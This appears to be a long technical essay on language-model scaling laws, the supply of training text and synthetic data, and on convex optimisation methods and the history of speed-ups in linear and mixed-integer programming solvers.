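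*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from the older advice to Chinchilla's balance was equivalent to using 1.75 to 4 times as much computing power, with the largest gains for the largest models. Stanford's AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), estimates that training compute doubles every five months. At that rate, the switch was equivalent to four to ten months of growth in computing, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

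### The corrected exponent

Hoffmann's fitted numbers turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the same formula again. They found β = 0.3658 (standard error 0.02), compared with the original unrounded value of 0.2849. One of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed that the team had averaged the errors over training runs instead of adding them up, which made the optimiser stop before it reached the best fit.

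The square-root rule helped to show that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported too narrow a range for an exponent calculated from α and β. Their range was only 0.001 wide, while Besiroglu and colleagues found one about 50 times wider. Narrowing a range 50-fold takes 50², or 2,500, times as many observations. That would have meant about 600,000 training runs, and the original team probably made fewer than 500.

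| Growth in data | Cut in data term, β = 0.28 | Cut in data term, β = 0.3658 | Cut at the theoretical limit, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 18% | 22% | 29% |
| 23% in a year | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| 2.4-fold in a year | 22% | 27% | 35% |
| Data needed to halve the term | 12 times | 7 times | 4 times |

Despite its higher exponent, the new fit predicts that extra data helps large models less than the original fit did. It also raised E, the loss that no amount of data can remove, from 1.69 to 1.82. For a model like Chinchilla, the data term is therefore only 0.075 instead of 0.14, and doubling the data lowers the loss by 0.017 instead of 0.025. The new fit also removed an inconsistency between the original fit, which implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, and Hoffmann's other two methods, which gave 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

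Researchers still disagree about the shape of the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's law linked model size and data. On one large collection of training runs, the combined formula cut the error in predicting results for datasets larger than those used for the fit from 1.98 to 0.88. But for the predictions furthest from the fitted runs, the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.32. Forecasts far beyond existing datasets are therefore less certain.

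### The supply of human text

Under Chinchilla's balance, the amount of data grows with the square root of computing power. If compute doubles every five months, it grows 5.3-fold in a year, which calls for about 2.3 times as much data. Datasets have grown about this fast. A later revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that language datasets grew 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. The AI Index reports a doubling every eight months, or 2.8-fold growth a year. Growth this fast was possible only because developers started with a tiny part of the text people had already written.

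Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text exists by starting with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their estimate was 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The last column of the table shows how long a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the size Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, would take to reach each total at 2.4-fold growth.

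| Source of text | Tokens | 44-terabyte drives needed | Years of growth from 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 12 | 2.5 |
| Web pages in search engines | 510 trillion | 47 | 4.0 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 282 | 6.1 |

Disk space is again no obstacle. Demand for text is growing so fast that doubling the supply with new sources postpones its exhaustion by only about ten months.

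Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of the web text left after removing duplicates without harming their models much. But developers can train on good text several times. With both adjustments, the effective supply is about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

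The 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. The smallest version of Llama 3 had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the text would run out about a year sooner if the largest models used five times the usual ratio.

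In August 2026, *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, still cited the range of 2026 to 2032. It also described how AI may reduce the supply of new text. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, received over 200,000 new questions a month at its peak. Within two years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that had fallen below 50,000 because programmers were asking chatbots instead.

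Training data runs short sooner in languages with less text online. Only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If Chinese also made up 1.3% of the tokens in pages indexed by search engines, those Chinese pages would contain about 7 trillion tokens, less than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.

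Private text could add more data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy, and the text belongs to several competing companies. Paying ten million people to type for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

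### Repeating and filtering data

The simplest way to stretch a limited supply of text is to train on it more than once. DeepMind had already done this on a small scale, training Chinchilla on the text of Wikipedia 3.4 times. The main study of repetition is Muennighoff and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Villalobos and colleagues report its finding that repetition can make up for the loss of up to 75% of the text, by using the remaining quarter four times. They also take from it an estimate that repetition can make a dataset as useful as one at most 3 to 15 times its size.

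This limit follows if each pass teaches the model a little less than the one before. If each pass is worth one-fifteenth less than the previous one, four passes are worth 3.6 times the original data, sixteen are worth 10 times, and no number of passes can be worth more than 15 times. Villalobos and colleagues assumed a maximum of 5 times, since going further wastes a lot of computing power. Repetition can even do harm, because a model that sees the same text too often may memorise it instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) criticises the repeated-data version of the scaling law for assuming that loss on unseen text never rises, when in practice it can.

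Filtering makes each token more useful. Developers remove duplicates and then use rules or another model to discard poor text. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues describe, the best model came from keeping only 10% of a raw web collection, and repeating that 10% worked at least as well as adding the rest. In 2001, Banko and Brill found a similar benefit from selecting examples. From a larger pool, they requested correct labels only for examples on which ten classifiers disagreed and for an equal number chosen at random. Programs trained on this selection beat those trained on the same number of examples taken in their original order, and the advantage grew with the size of the pool.

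Filtering beyond the basic level seems to help less. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study in which selecting data helped less than tripling the dataset, and another in which it helped about as much as adding 20% more data. With β = 0.28, tripling the data cuts the data term by 26%, and adding 20% cuts it by 5%. Better data also accounts for an unknown part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress.

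### Synthetic data and checkable tasks

Models can also write their own training data, known as synthetic data. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Models can therefore produce enough text, but a model that learns from its own output may learn its own mistakes. Villalobos and colleagues describe studies in which repeated training on model output made the text more and more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text, or making the synthetic text more varied, reduces the damage.

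Long before modern language models, Banko and Brill found that adding text labelled by classifiers can raise accuracy at first and then lower it. They trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, let them label more text, and kept only the examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy in choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% when they added 100 million words labelled this way. With 500 million words it fell to 95.9%, below where it had started. Training on the whole billion words with correct labels gave 98.8%. In a separate check on four common pairs of words, the ten classifiers were wrong about 13% of the time even when they all agreed, because they had learned from the same million words and so made many of the same errors.

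An independent check avoids much of this problem. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or work out who won a game. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts such a task many times, and the optimiser makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one correct solution. The checker can pick out a correct solution, which gives the model a better example to learn from than its usual output.

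DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. Because of such successes, Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the shortage of text. They were less sure that it would work for tasks such as writing an essay, where no simple program can check whether the result is good. Training on checkable tasks needs relatively little stored text, but it does need a supply of suitable problems and a great deal of computing power to attempt them.

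### Loss and particular abilities

Loss should fall smoothly as data grows smoothly, but loss is an average over all kinds of text. Muennighoff and colleagues call loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. Some abilities appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly.

Gopher and Chinchilla show how loosely a model's loss can be connected to its performance on particular tasks. The original scaling law predicts that Chinchilla's loss should be 2.4% lower than Gopher's, and the corrected law predicts 1.3%. On MMLU, Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four. Its score was 46% in college physics, up from Gopher's 34%, but only 32% in college mathematics, down from 37%. Both models scored 41% on machine learning. Chance may explain the fall in mathematics, since a test with 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. The 12-point gain in physics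 is harder to attribute to chance, and nobody could have predicted it from a 2% change in loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also generated 25,000 samples of text from each model and found almost no difference in how toxic the text was.

People who forecast test scores directly also did poorly. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt collected predictions for MMLU from 73 forecasters. On average, they expected the best score to be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022. A straight line through the two forecasts would not reach that score until early 2024.

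## How convex optimisation works and how its methods improved

If a model's loss is convex, mathematicians can prove that a training method will find the lowest loss and can say roughly how many steps it will take. Better methods need far fewer steps. On an ordinary regression problem with a million examples, they can cut the computing time from nearly eight hours to a few seconds without changing the answer.

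### Convex sets and functions

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex. A crescent is not, because a line between its two tips crosses empty space. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two points on the graph. Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, a monograph on the theory, writes both definitions with a number γ between 0 and 1:

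set: if x and y belong to it, so does (1 − γ)x + γy

function: f((1 − γ)x + γy) ≤ (1 − γ)f(x) + γf(y)

For f(x) = x², with x = 0, y = 4 and γ = ½, the left side is f(2) = 4. The right side is the average of 0 and 16, which is 8, so the graph lies below the line at that point.

It follows from the definition that a local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. Suppose x were a local minimum, but some distant point y were lower. The straight line from x to y would slope downwards, and the graph between them can't rise above that line. Points right beside x would therefore be lower than x, which contradicts the assumption.

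Other functions have no such guarantee. The graph of (w² − 1)² + 0.3w has two valleys. Gradient descent with small steps from w = 2 stops near w = 0.96, where the value is 0.29, even though the value near w = −1.04 is lower, at −0.31. The slope near w = 0.96 is zero and does not indicate that a deeper valley exists.

The graph of a convex function lies on or above each of its tangent lines, so the slope at one point limits how far the function can fall elsewhere. If the slope at the current point is 0.001 and the solution is at most 10 units away, the current value is at most 0.01 above the minimum. A program can use such a bound to decide when to stop.

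### Learning methods with convex losses

Several standard learning methods are convex. Each predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs, and the loss on each example is a convex function of the prediction. The total loss is also convex because it is a sum of convex functions.

- Least squares adds up the squared gaps between predictions and correct values.
- The lasso adds to this a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects the useful inputs.
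- Logistic regression sorts examples into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. If m is the prediction multiplied by the correct label, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)).
- A support vector machine also separates two classes, but its loss is max(0, 1 − m), with a penalty on the squared weights.

A clearly correct prediction, with m = 2, has a loss of 0.13 in logistic regression and 0 in a support vector machine. A wrong one, with m = −1, has a loss of 1.31 and 2 respectively. Counting mistakes would be more natural, but that loss jumps from 0 to 1 as a prediction changes sign, so it isn't convex. Researchers replaced it with a convex loss that they could minimise reliably.

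Bubeck also describes how convex optimisation can fill in the missing entries of a table, such as the ratings customers would give films they have not seen. Many problems that do not look convex have an equivalent or approximate convex form, which is one reason the theory has so many uses.

### How fast the error shrinks

In *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, Wright (2025) explains how to turn a convergence rate into a number of steps. For instance, if the error after k steps is at most 1 ÷ k, reaching an error of one in a million takes a million steps. The table applies the same calculation to other rates, with all constants set to 1.

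| Error after k steps | Steps to reach one in a million | Steps to reach one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ √k | 1 trillion | 1 million trillion |
| 1 ÷ k | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 1 ÷ k² | 1,000 | about 32,000 |
| Falls by 1% at each step | about 1,400 | about 2,100 |
| Starts at 0.1 and squares at each step | 3 | 4 |

Mathematicians call it "linear" convergence when the error falls by a fixed percentage at each step, because the error then forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Reducing the error from a millionth of its starting value to a billionth takes only 50% more steps with linear convergence, but a thousand times as many at a rate of 1 ÷ k.

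### Gradient descent in a narrow valley

Suppose a least-squares model is trained on a million houses to predict price from 1,000 measurements of each house. Floor areas are around 100, while bathroom counts are around 1. The curvature of the squared error in each weight grows with the square of the input it multiplies, so the loss curves about 10,000 times more sharply along the floor-area weight than along the bathroom weight. This ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, κ.

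A surface with κ = 10,000 looks like a long, narrow valley. In two dimensions, take the loss ½(10,000u² + v²). A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies u by (1 − 10,000η) and v by (1 − η). If η is above 0.0002, u changes sign and grows at every step, so the method fails. With η = 0.0001, u falls to zero at once, but v shrinks by only 0.01% per step. To reduce v to a millionth of its starting value takes k steps, where

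(1 − 0.0001)^k = 0.000001, so k ≈ 10,000 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 138,000

The number of steps is therefore about κ × ln(1 ÷ ε), where ε is the accuracy. A better choice of η, or a different measure of the error, can halve that number. Each step uses every house and takes about 2 billion multiplications. A computer that does 10 billion a second would take 0.2 seconds per step and 7.7 hours in all.

Dividing all the floor areas by 100 would remove this problem. Strongly correlated inputs cause the same problem and are harder to fix. Two rescaled measurements with a correlation of 0.9998, such as the areas of floor and ceiling, also give a condition number of 10,000. If the valley floor may be flat in some direction, the guarantee for gradient descent weakens to an error proportional to 1 ÷ k.

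### Nesterov's acceleration

In 1983 the Soviet mathematician Yurii Nesterov published a small change to gradient descent that makes it much faster in narrow valleys. The method first moves a little further in the direction of its last step, then takes the gradient there:

look-ahead point = current point + β × (current point − previous point)

new point = look-ahead point − η × (gradient at the look-ahead point)

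When the condition number κ is known, a standard choice is β = (√κ − 1) ÷ (√κ + 1), which is 99 ÷ 101, or about 0.98, in the example. Successive gradients along the valley floor point the same way, so their effects build up. With β = 0.98, a steady slope eventually produces steps about 50 times as long as those of ordinary gradient descent. Gradients across the valley cancel out when they point in opposite directions.

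The error now falls by about 1 ÷ √κ per step, or 1% instead of 0.01%. The house-price model therefore needs about 1,400 steps (100 × 13.8), up to constants. Each step takes almost the same time as before, because it adds only a few multiplications per parameter and a copy of the previous point, so the calculation takes less than five minutes. When the valley floor may be flat, acceleration improves the rate from 1 ÷ k to 1 ÷ k².

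According to *Acceleration Methods* (2021), researchers long found this gain somewhat mysterious. Nesterov's proof is mostly algebra, and the loss can rise during some steps, so the picture of a ball rolling steadily downhill doesn't fully explain the gain.

Gradient descent can also speed up without any memory of earlier steps. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work written when he received the Gauss Prize, cites a 2023 paper on "silver" step sizes. These mix many short steps with occasional very long ones that would be disastrous if repeated. They reduce the number of steps in the example from 138,000 to about 19,000, but Nesterov's method, which is forty years older, is still faster.

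### Newton's method and interior points

Newton's method measures curvature as well as slope. It builds a table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, and uses it to rescale the gradient:

new point = old point − (inverse of the Hessian) × gradient

In the valley above, this divides the slope in u by 10,000 and the slope in v by 1, so both coordinates reach zero in one step. The condition number no longer matters, at least in exact arithmetic. A non-quadratic loss, such as that of logistic regression, takes several steps, but close to the solution each step roughly squares the error.

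The drawback of Newton's method is the amount of computation each step takes. For 1,000 inputs and a million houses, building the Hessian takes about a trillion multiplications, or 100 seconds on the same computer. Newton's method is still faster than acceleration in this example. With a million parameters, however, the Hessian would have a trillion entries and fill 8 terabytes, and solving the equations would take roughly 10^18 operations, or three years. Pure Newton's method is therefore practical for models with thousands of parameters but not for those with billions.

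Interior-point methods extend Newton's method to problems with constraints. They add a barrier to the objective, a term that grows without limit as a point approaches the edge of the permitted region. Suppose the task is to minimise x, subject to x ≥ 1. The method minimises

x − t × log(x − 1)

whose lowest point is x = 1 + t. It starts with a large t and lowers it in stages. For t = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the best points are 2, 1.1 and 1.01, and each one is a good starting point for the Newton steps of the next stage. The path approaches the true answer, x = 1, from inside the permitted region.

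Wright gives a typical guarantee that a problem with n variables can be solved to accuracy ε in a number of steps proportional to √n × log(1 ÷ ε), with about n³ operations per step. For 10,000 variables and an accuracy of one in a million, √n × ln(1 ÷ ε) is about 1,400, but actual solvers usually finish in a few dozen steps. *Acceleration Methods* describes interior-point methods as the best choice for medium-sized problems, while the largest ones still need methods with less computation per step.

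### Learning from one example at a time

Gradient descent on the house-price model uses all million houses to compute each change to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent picks one house at random and uses only the gradient of its loss, so each step takes a millionth of the computation. The direction is right on average but noisy, and the learning rate must shrink over time for the noise to average out. After k steps, the error is proportional to 1 ÷ k if the valley is known to curve in every direction, and to 1 ÷ √k otherwise. The DeepMind team compared the data exponent β in its scaling law with a theoretical limit of 0.5, which corresponds to the slower rate.

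Stochastic gradient descent works very well when a rough answer is enough. If the noise is moderate, it needs about κ ÷ ε steps. Reaching an error of 1% then takes a million steps, which is one pass through the houses and takes 0.2 seconds. Ordinary gradient descent would need 46,000 passes and more than two and a half hours to reach the same error. But for an error of one in a million, the stochastic method needs 10 billion steps, which take about half an hour, and accelerated gradient descent is faster.

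From 2012 researchers found ways to keep the cheap steps and remove most of the noise. One of these variance-reduction methods occasionally stores a snapshot of the weights and computes the average gradient over all the houses there. For each random house it then moves against

(gradient for this house now) − (gradient for this house at the snapshot) + (average gradient at the snapshot)

The first two terms nearly cancel when the current weights are close to the snapshot. As both approach the solution, the noise disappears and the learning rate no longer has to shrink. For N examples, the method needs about (N + κ) × ln(1 ÷ ε) single-example gradients, where κ now depends on the most sharply curved example. If κ is still about 10,000, the total is 14 million gradients, or 14 passes through the data.

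| Method | Cost of one step | Steps in the example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | All examples | 138,000 | 7.7 hours |
| Nesterov's acceleration | All examples | 1,400 | 5 minutes |
| Newton's method | All examples, plus the Hessian | 1 | 100 seconds |
| Stochastic gradient descent | One example | 10 billion | 33 minutes |
| Variance reduction | One or two examples, with occasional full passes | 14 million | 3 seconds |

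These times leave out constants, which could easily multiply any of them by three or more. The first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand, so the gap would remain large with the constants included. The size of the gap also depends on the problem. With κ = 10, gradient descent would need only about 140 passes, and variance reduction would be about ten times faster.

### The lower bounds of Nemirovski and Yudin

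In the 1970s Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin asked how fast any possible method could be. In their model, as Bubeck describes it, an algorithm has unlimited computing power but does not know the function. It can learn about the function only by choosing a point and querying an oracle, which returns information such as the function's value and slope at that point. They measured a method's speed by the number of queries it needed.

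A row of weights connected by springs shows why many queries may be necessary. A constant force pulls on the first weight, and the task is to find the row's resting position, which minimises a convex energy function. The first gradient shows a force on only the first weight. Once that weight moves, the next gradient also shows a force on the second. A method that builds its steps from the gradients it has seen can move at most one more weight per query, so after 100 queries it has no information about the 101st. On a long enough row, the method's error after k queries is at least a constant divided by k².

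Nesterov's method achieves the 1 ÷ k² rate on every smooth convex function, so Wright calls it optimal, meaning that no other method in its class can improve the worst case by more than a constant factor. A similar argument for functions with condition number κ gives a minimum number of steps proportional to √κ × ln(1 ÷ ε). In the house-price example, acceleration cut the number of steps a hundredfold, from 138,000 to 1,400. The lower bound rules out another hundredfold cut, to 14 steps, for methods that use only gradients of the whole loss.

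Mathematicians have proved that querying many points at once can't greatly reduce the number of rounds needed in the worst case, if the problem has enough dimensions. Extra processors can still make each gradient faster to compute.

*ORF523* (2013), a set of lecture notes on optimisation, points out that for gradient methods the number of queries need not depend on the number of parameters. A model with a billion parameters requires more computation per step, but it does not need more steps simply because of its size. The notes call this result astonishing and credit it with making gradient methods suitable for very large problems.

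The bounds apply only to methods that treat the loss as a black box. Bubeck remarks that this seems wasteful for a problem like the lasso, whose full formula is known. Variance reduction is faster because it uses the fact that the loss is a sum over examples, and interior-point methods use the formulas of the constraints. These approaches also have limits. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* cites lower bounds for methods that use second derivatives, along with a 2026 paper on matching them.

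A lower bound describes the hardest problem in a class, and most problems are easier. One reason, according to Wright, is that theoretical analyses use the greatest curvature found anywhere on the surface, while the curvature near the path a method takes may be much lower. Progress on practical problems can therefore continue after a method has become optimal in theory.

### Linear programming, where theory and practice diverged

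Linear programming is convex optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are straight-line formulas. Suppose a bakery makes x batches of bread and y batches of cakes, earning 3 pounds per batch of bread and 5 per batch of cakes. A batch of bread needs one hour in the oven and a batch of cakes needs two, and the oven is available for 8 hours, so x + 2y ≤ 8. There is enough flour for at most 6 batches of bread. The permitted plans form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0), (6, 1) and (0, 4), and at least one corner is always a best plan.

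The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges. From (0, 0) it might go to (0, 4), which earns 20 pounds, and then to (6, 1), which earns 23. Both neighbours of that corner earn less, so the method stops, and convexity guarantees that no better plan exists.

Large problems have too many corners to check one by one. If 50 variables can each range from 0 to 1, there are 2^50 corners, and a computer checking a million per second would need 36 years. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built distorted cubes on which the simplex method, with Dantzig's usual rule for choosing an edge, visits every corner. The method is almost never this slow on practical problems. Huiberts (2026) writes in *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* that it is much faster than theory can explain.

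Leonid Khachiyan gave the first guarantee of a fast solution in 1979, using the ellipsoid method. The method surrounds the permitted region with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and tests its centre. If the centre breaks a constraint, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. The number of operations grows polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

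The ellipsoid method was a landmark in theory but too slow to be useful in everyday work. With 1,000 variables, the standard guarantee is that each step reduces the ellipsoid's volume by about 0.05%. Halving the ellipsoid's width in every direction means dividing its volume by 2^1,000, which takes about 1.4 million steps at that rate. An interior-point solver usually solves a problem of that size in a few dozen steps.

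Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 algorithm was guaranteed to run in polynomial time and was also fast in practice. It moved through the interior of the feasible region and led to modern interior-point methods. Wright considers this a striking example of how the search for a better theoretical guarantee eventually produced important practical software. However, much of the measured progress in that software came from engineering that no theorem describes.

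Khachiyan and Karmarkar proved limits on the number of arithmetic operations their methods need, but those limits depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. If the bakery wrote its prices to ten decimal places, the methods might need more operations, even with the same products and ovens. A strongly polynomial algorithm would have a limit that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Whether one exists remained an open question for another four decades, and the mathematician Stephen Smale put the search for one on his 1998 list of great problems for the next century.

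On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a solution produced by an internal AI model. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the paper is 58 pages long, that the algorithm uses no randomness, and that the proof-checking program Lean has verified key claims. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that the mathematician Jesús De Loera is organising an online seminar on this and related results.

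The same release settled a question about the simplex method. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that a short path of edges connects any two corners of such a region. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) notes that this would have explained why the simplex method needs so few steps in practice. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its paths were only 5% longer than Hirsch's limit. The AI model proved that in some regions the shortest path grows faster than any polynomial. Therefore, no rule for choosing edges can make the traditional simplex method polynomial on every problem.

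In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts sees little practical importance in this negative result. The smallest region in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real simplex programs do not follow edges exactly. They are full of "special tricks and dark floating-point magic", including small deliberate changes to the constraints. Huiberts had already helped prove that a simplex method with such changes runs in polynomial time.

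Nobody seems to have published running times for the new strongly polynomial algorithm as of early December 2026. The theorem limits how the number of operations grows in the worst case, which does not show that the algorithm is a faster way to solve linear programs, as Faisal calls it. The limit could still be enormous. For example, n^10 is a polynomial, and for 1,000 variables it allows 10^30 operations. Commercial solvers also store numbers with about 16 digits, so they rarely handle the extremely long numbers for which the new guarantee matters most.

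| Method | Guarantee | Speed in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex, 1947 | Exponential worst cases for common rules | Fast, and still in wide use |
| Ellipsoid, 1979 | Polynomial | Far too slow |
| Karmarkar's, 1984 | Polynomial | Good, especially in later versions |
| AI-found algorithm, 2026 | Strongly polynomial | No published timings |

The best proven guarantee improved abruptly in 1979 and 2026, but the time that companies needed to solve their scheduling problems showed no such change in 1979 and has shown none so far in 2026. The new algorithm may still matter, because the ellipsoid method also led researchers to look for polynomial methods that worked well. But until timings are available, users of linear programming have little basis for expecting a gain.

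### Why a faster solver cannot find a better optimum

A short calculation proves that the bakery can't earn more than 23 pounds. Multiplying the oven constraint, x + 2y ≤ 8, by 2.5 gives 2.5x + 5y ≤ 20, and multiplying the flour constraint, x ≤ 6, by 0.5 gives 0.5x ≤ 3. Adding these gives 3x + 5y ≤ 23, and the left side is the bakery's profit. Every linear program with an optimal solution has a proof of this kind. This is called strong duality.

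The same limit holds for a convex training loss. Its minimum depends on the data and the form of the model, and every correct solver converges to that value. In the house-price example, gradient descent after 7.7 hours and variance reduction after three seconds would reach the same loss, to within about one part in a million. An algorithm a thousand times faster than variance reduction could lower the loss by only about another millionth.

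Two solvers may nevertheless return different weights. If the same measurement appears twice in the data, a weight of 3 on the first copy and 0 on the second gives the same predictions as 0 and 3, and both pairs have the lowest possible training loss. Their predictions would differ for a new house on which the two entries disagreed, perhaps because of a typing error. Changing the solver can therefore affect performance on new data, but not because the new solver is faster or slower.

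A faster method reaches a lower loss if time runs out before a slower one has converged. After five minutes, gradient descent would have taken 1,500 steps and removed only 14% of the error along the valley floor, while the accelerated method would have essentially converged. The advantage is largest when the deadline is tight and disappears once both methods have converged.

Even complete convergence may help little, because a model trained on a sample of houses has sampling error, as a poll does. Reducing the optimisation error far below that level lowers the training loss slightly without noticeably improving the predictions.

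A faster solver is more valuable when engineers use the saved time to change the problem. To choose the strength of a lasso's penalty, they might test 20 settings on each of ten divisions of the data, which means 200 training runs. These would take 64 days at 7.7 hours each, but only ten minutes at three seconds each. They could also train on more houses or add more measurements. Any resulting improvement comes from changing the problem, but the faster solver makes those changes practical.

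Adding data doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model can only draw straight lines. The best line is y = 1/3, which has an average squared error of 0.089. Neither a better solver nor more data can lower that error. Adding x² as a second input reduces it to zero, and the problem is still convex.

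## How much faster solvers have become, and how evenly

Better algorithms made linear programming about a thousand times faster between 1987 and 2001, and about nine times faster over the next twenty years. Mixed-integer programming, which is harder, improved less evenly. The speedup was over a thousand times larger for some problems than for others, and many problems that no solver could solve in 2001 now take a few minutes.

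### Separating hardware from algorithms

Researchers measure the effect of better algorithms by running an old and a new solver on the same computer, and the effect of hardware by running the same solver on an old and a new computer. Suppose an old solver takes 1,800 seconds on an old computer and 90 seconds on a new one, and a new solver takes 10 seconds on the new computer. Hardware then accounts for a factor of 20 and algorithms for a factor of 9, and the total speed-up is 20 × 9 = 180.

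In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) found these same average factors for linear programs. To measure the effect of hardware, they ran a solver from 2000 on a surviving Pentium III computer and on a modern desktop. The desktop was 21 times faster on average over 33 linear programs, but the factor ranged from 16 to nearly 47. In a second test, on network problems, the desktop was about 20 times faster, but only about 10 times faster when other programs kept its processor busy.

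The speedup can't be divided cleanly between algorithms and hardware. The new solvers don't run on the old computer, so nobody can measure their speed on it. They can also use eight processor cores and far more memory, while most of the old ones use a single core. In a test on the new computer, the gain from these extra resources is counted as algorithmic, although it also depends on hardware that few people had in 2001.

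### Linear programs from 1987 to 2003

Robert Bixby, who helped found the companies behind the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, made the best-known early measurements of solver speed. According to Koch and colleagues, he concluded that computers and algorithms had each become about a thousand times faster between 1987 and 2001. Together, these gains made solving about a million times faster, enough to cut a year of computing to about half a minute.

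*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby solved it with three versions of CPLEX on the same 2 GHz computer. He started the 1988 version in Houston on 13 November 2002, and it was still running when he checked on it from Berlin, Dagstuhl and Amsterdam.

| Version | Time | Speed-up since 1988 |
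|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The mathematician Martin Grötschel famously claimed that what seems to be the same model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took one minute in 2003, a factor of 43 million. Nobody measured the 82 years, but if computers became about 1,000 times faster over the period, a run of 29.8 days on the newer computer would have taken 29,800 days, or 82 years, on one from 1988.

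The algorithmic part of this gain is equivalent to speed doubling every year. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, suspects that Grötschel picked the example because its speed-up was so large, and Bixby's broader tests support this. Between 1997 and 2001, the average speed-up over 677 linear programs was only 2.3 times, although models with more than 500,000 rows were solved over 20 times faster. Solving the production-planning model became 91 times faster between 1997 and 2003.

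The average of 2.3 is a geometric mean, which multiplies the speed-ups together and takes a root. For speed-ups of 2 and 200, the geometric mean is 20, while the ordinary average is 101. Solver researchers prefer the geometric mean because a single very large speed-up affects it less.

### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route. This requirement makes the problem non-convex. If a variable can only be 0 or 1, for example, the midpoint, 0.5, is not allowed. Solvers still rely on convex subproblems, because they repeatedly drop the whole-number requirement and solve the resulting linear program.

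Suppose the bakery in the earlier example has its oven for 7 hours instead of 8 and can bake only whole batches. Bread still earns 3 pounds a batch and cakes 5, and there is still flour for 6 batches of bread. Without the whole-number requirement, the best plan is 6 batches of bread and half a batch of cakes, which earns 20.50 pounds, so no whole-number plan can earn more than that. The solver splits the problem into one case with no cakes and another with at least one batch. The best plan without cakes earns 18 pounds. The best plan overall is 5 batches of bread and 1 of cakes, which earns 20 pounds.

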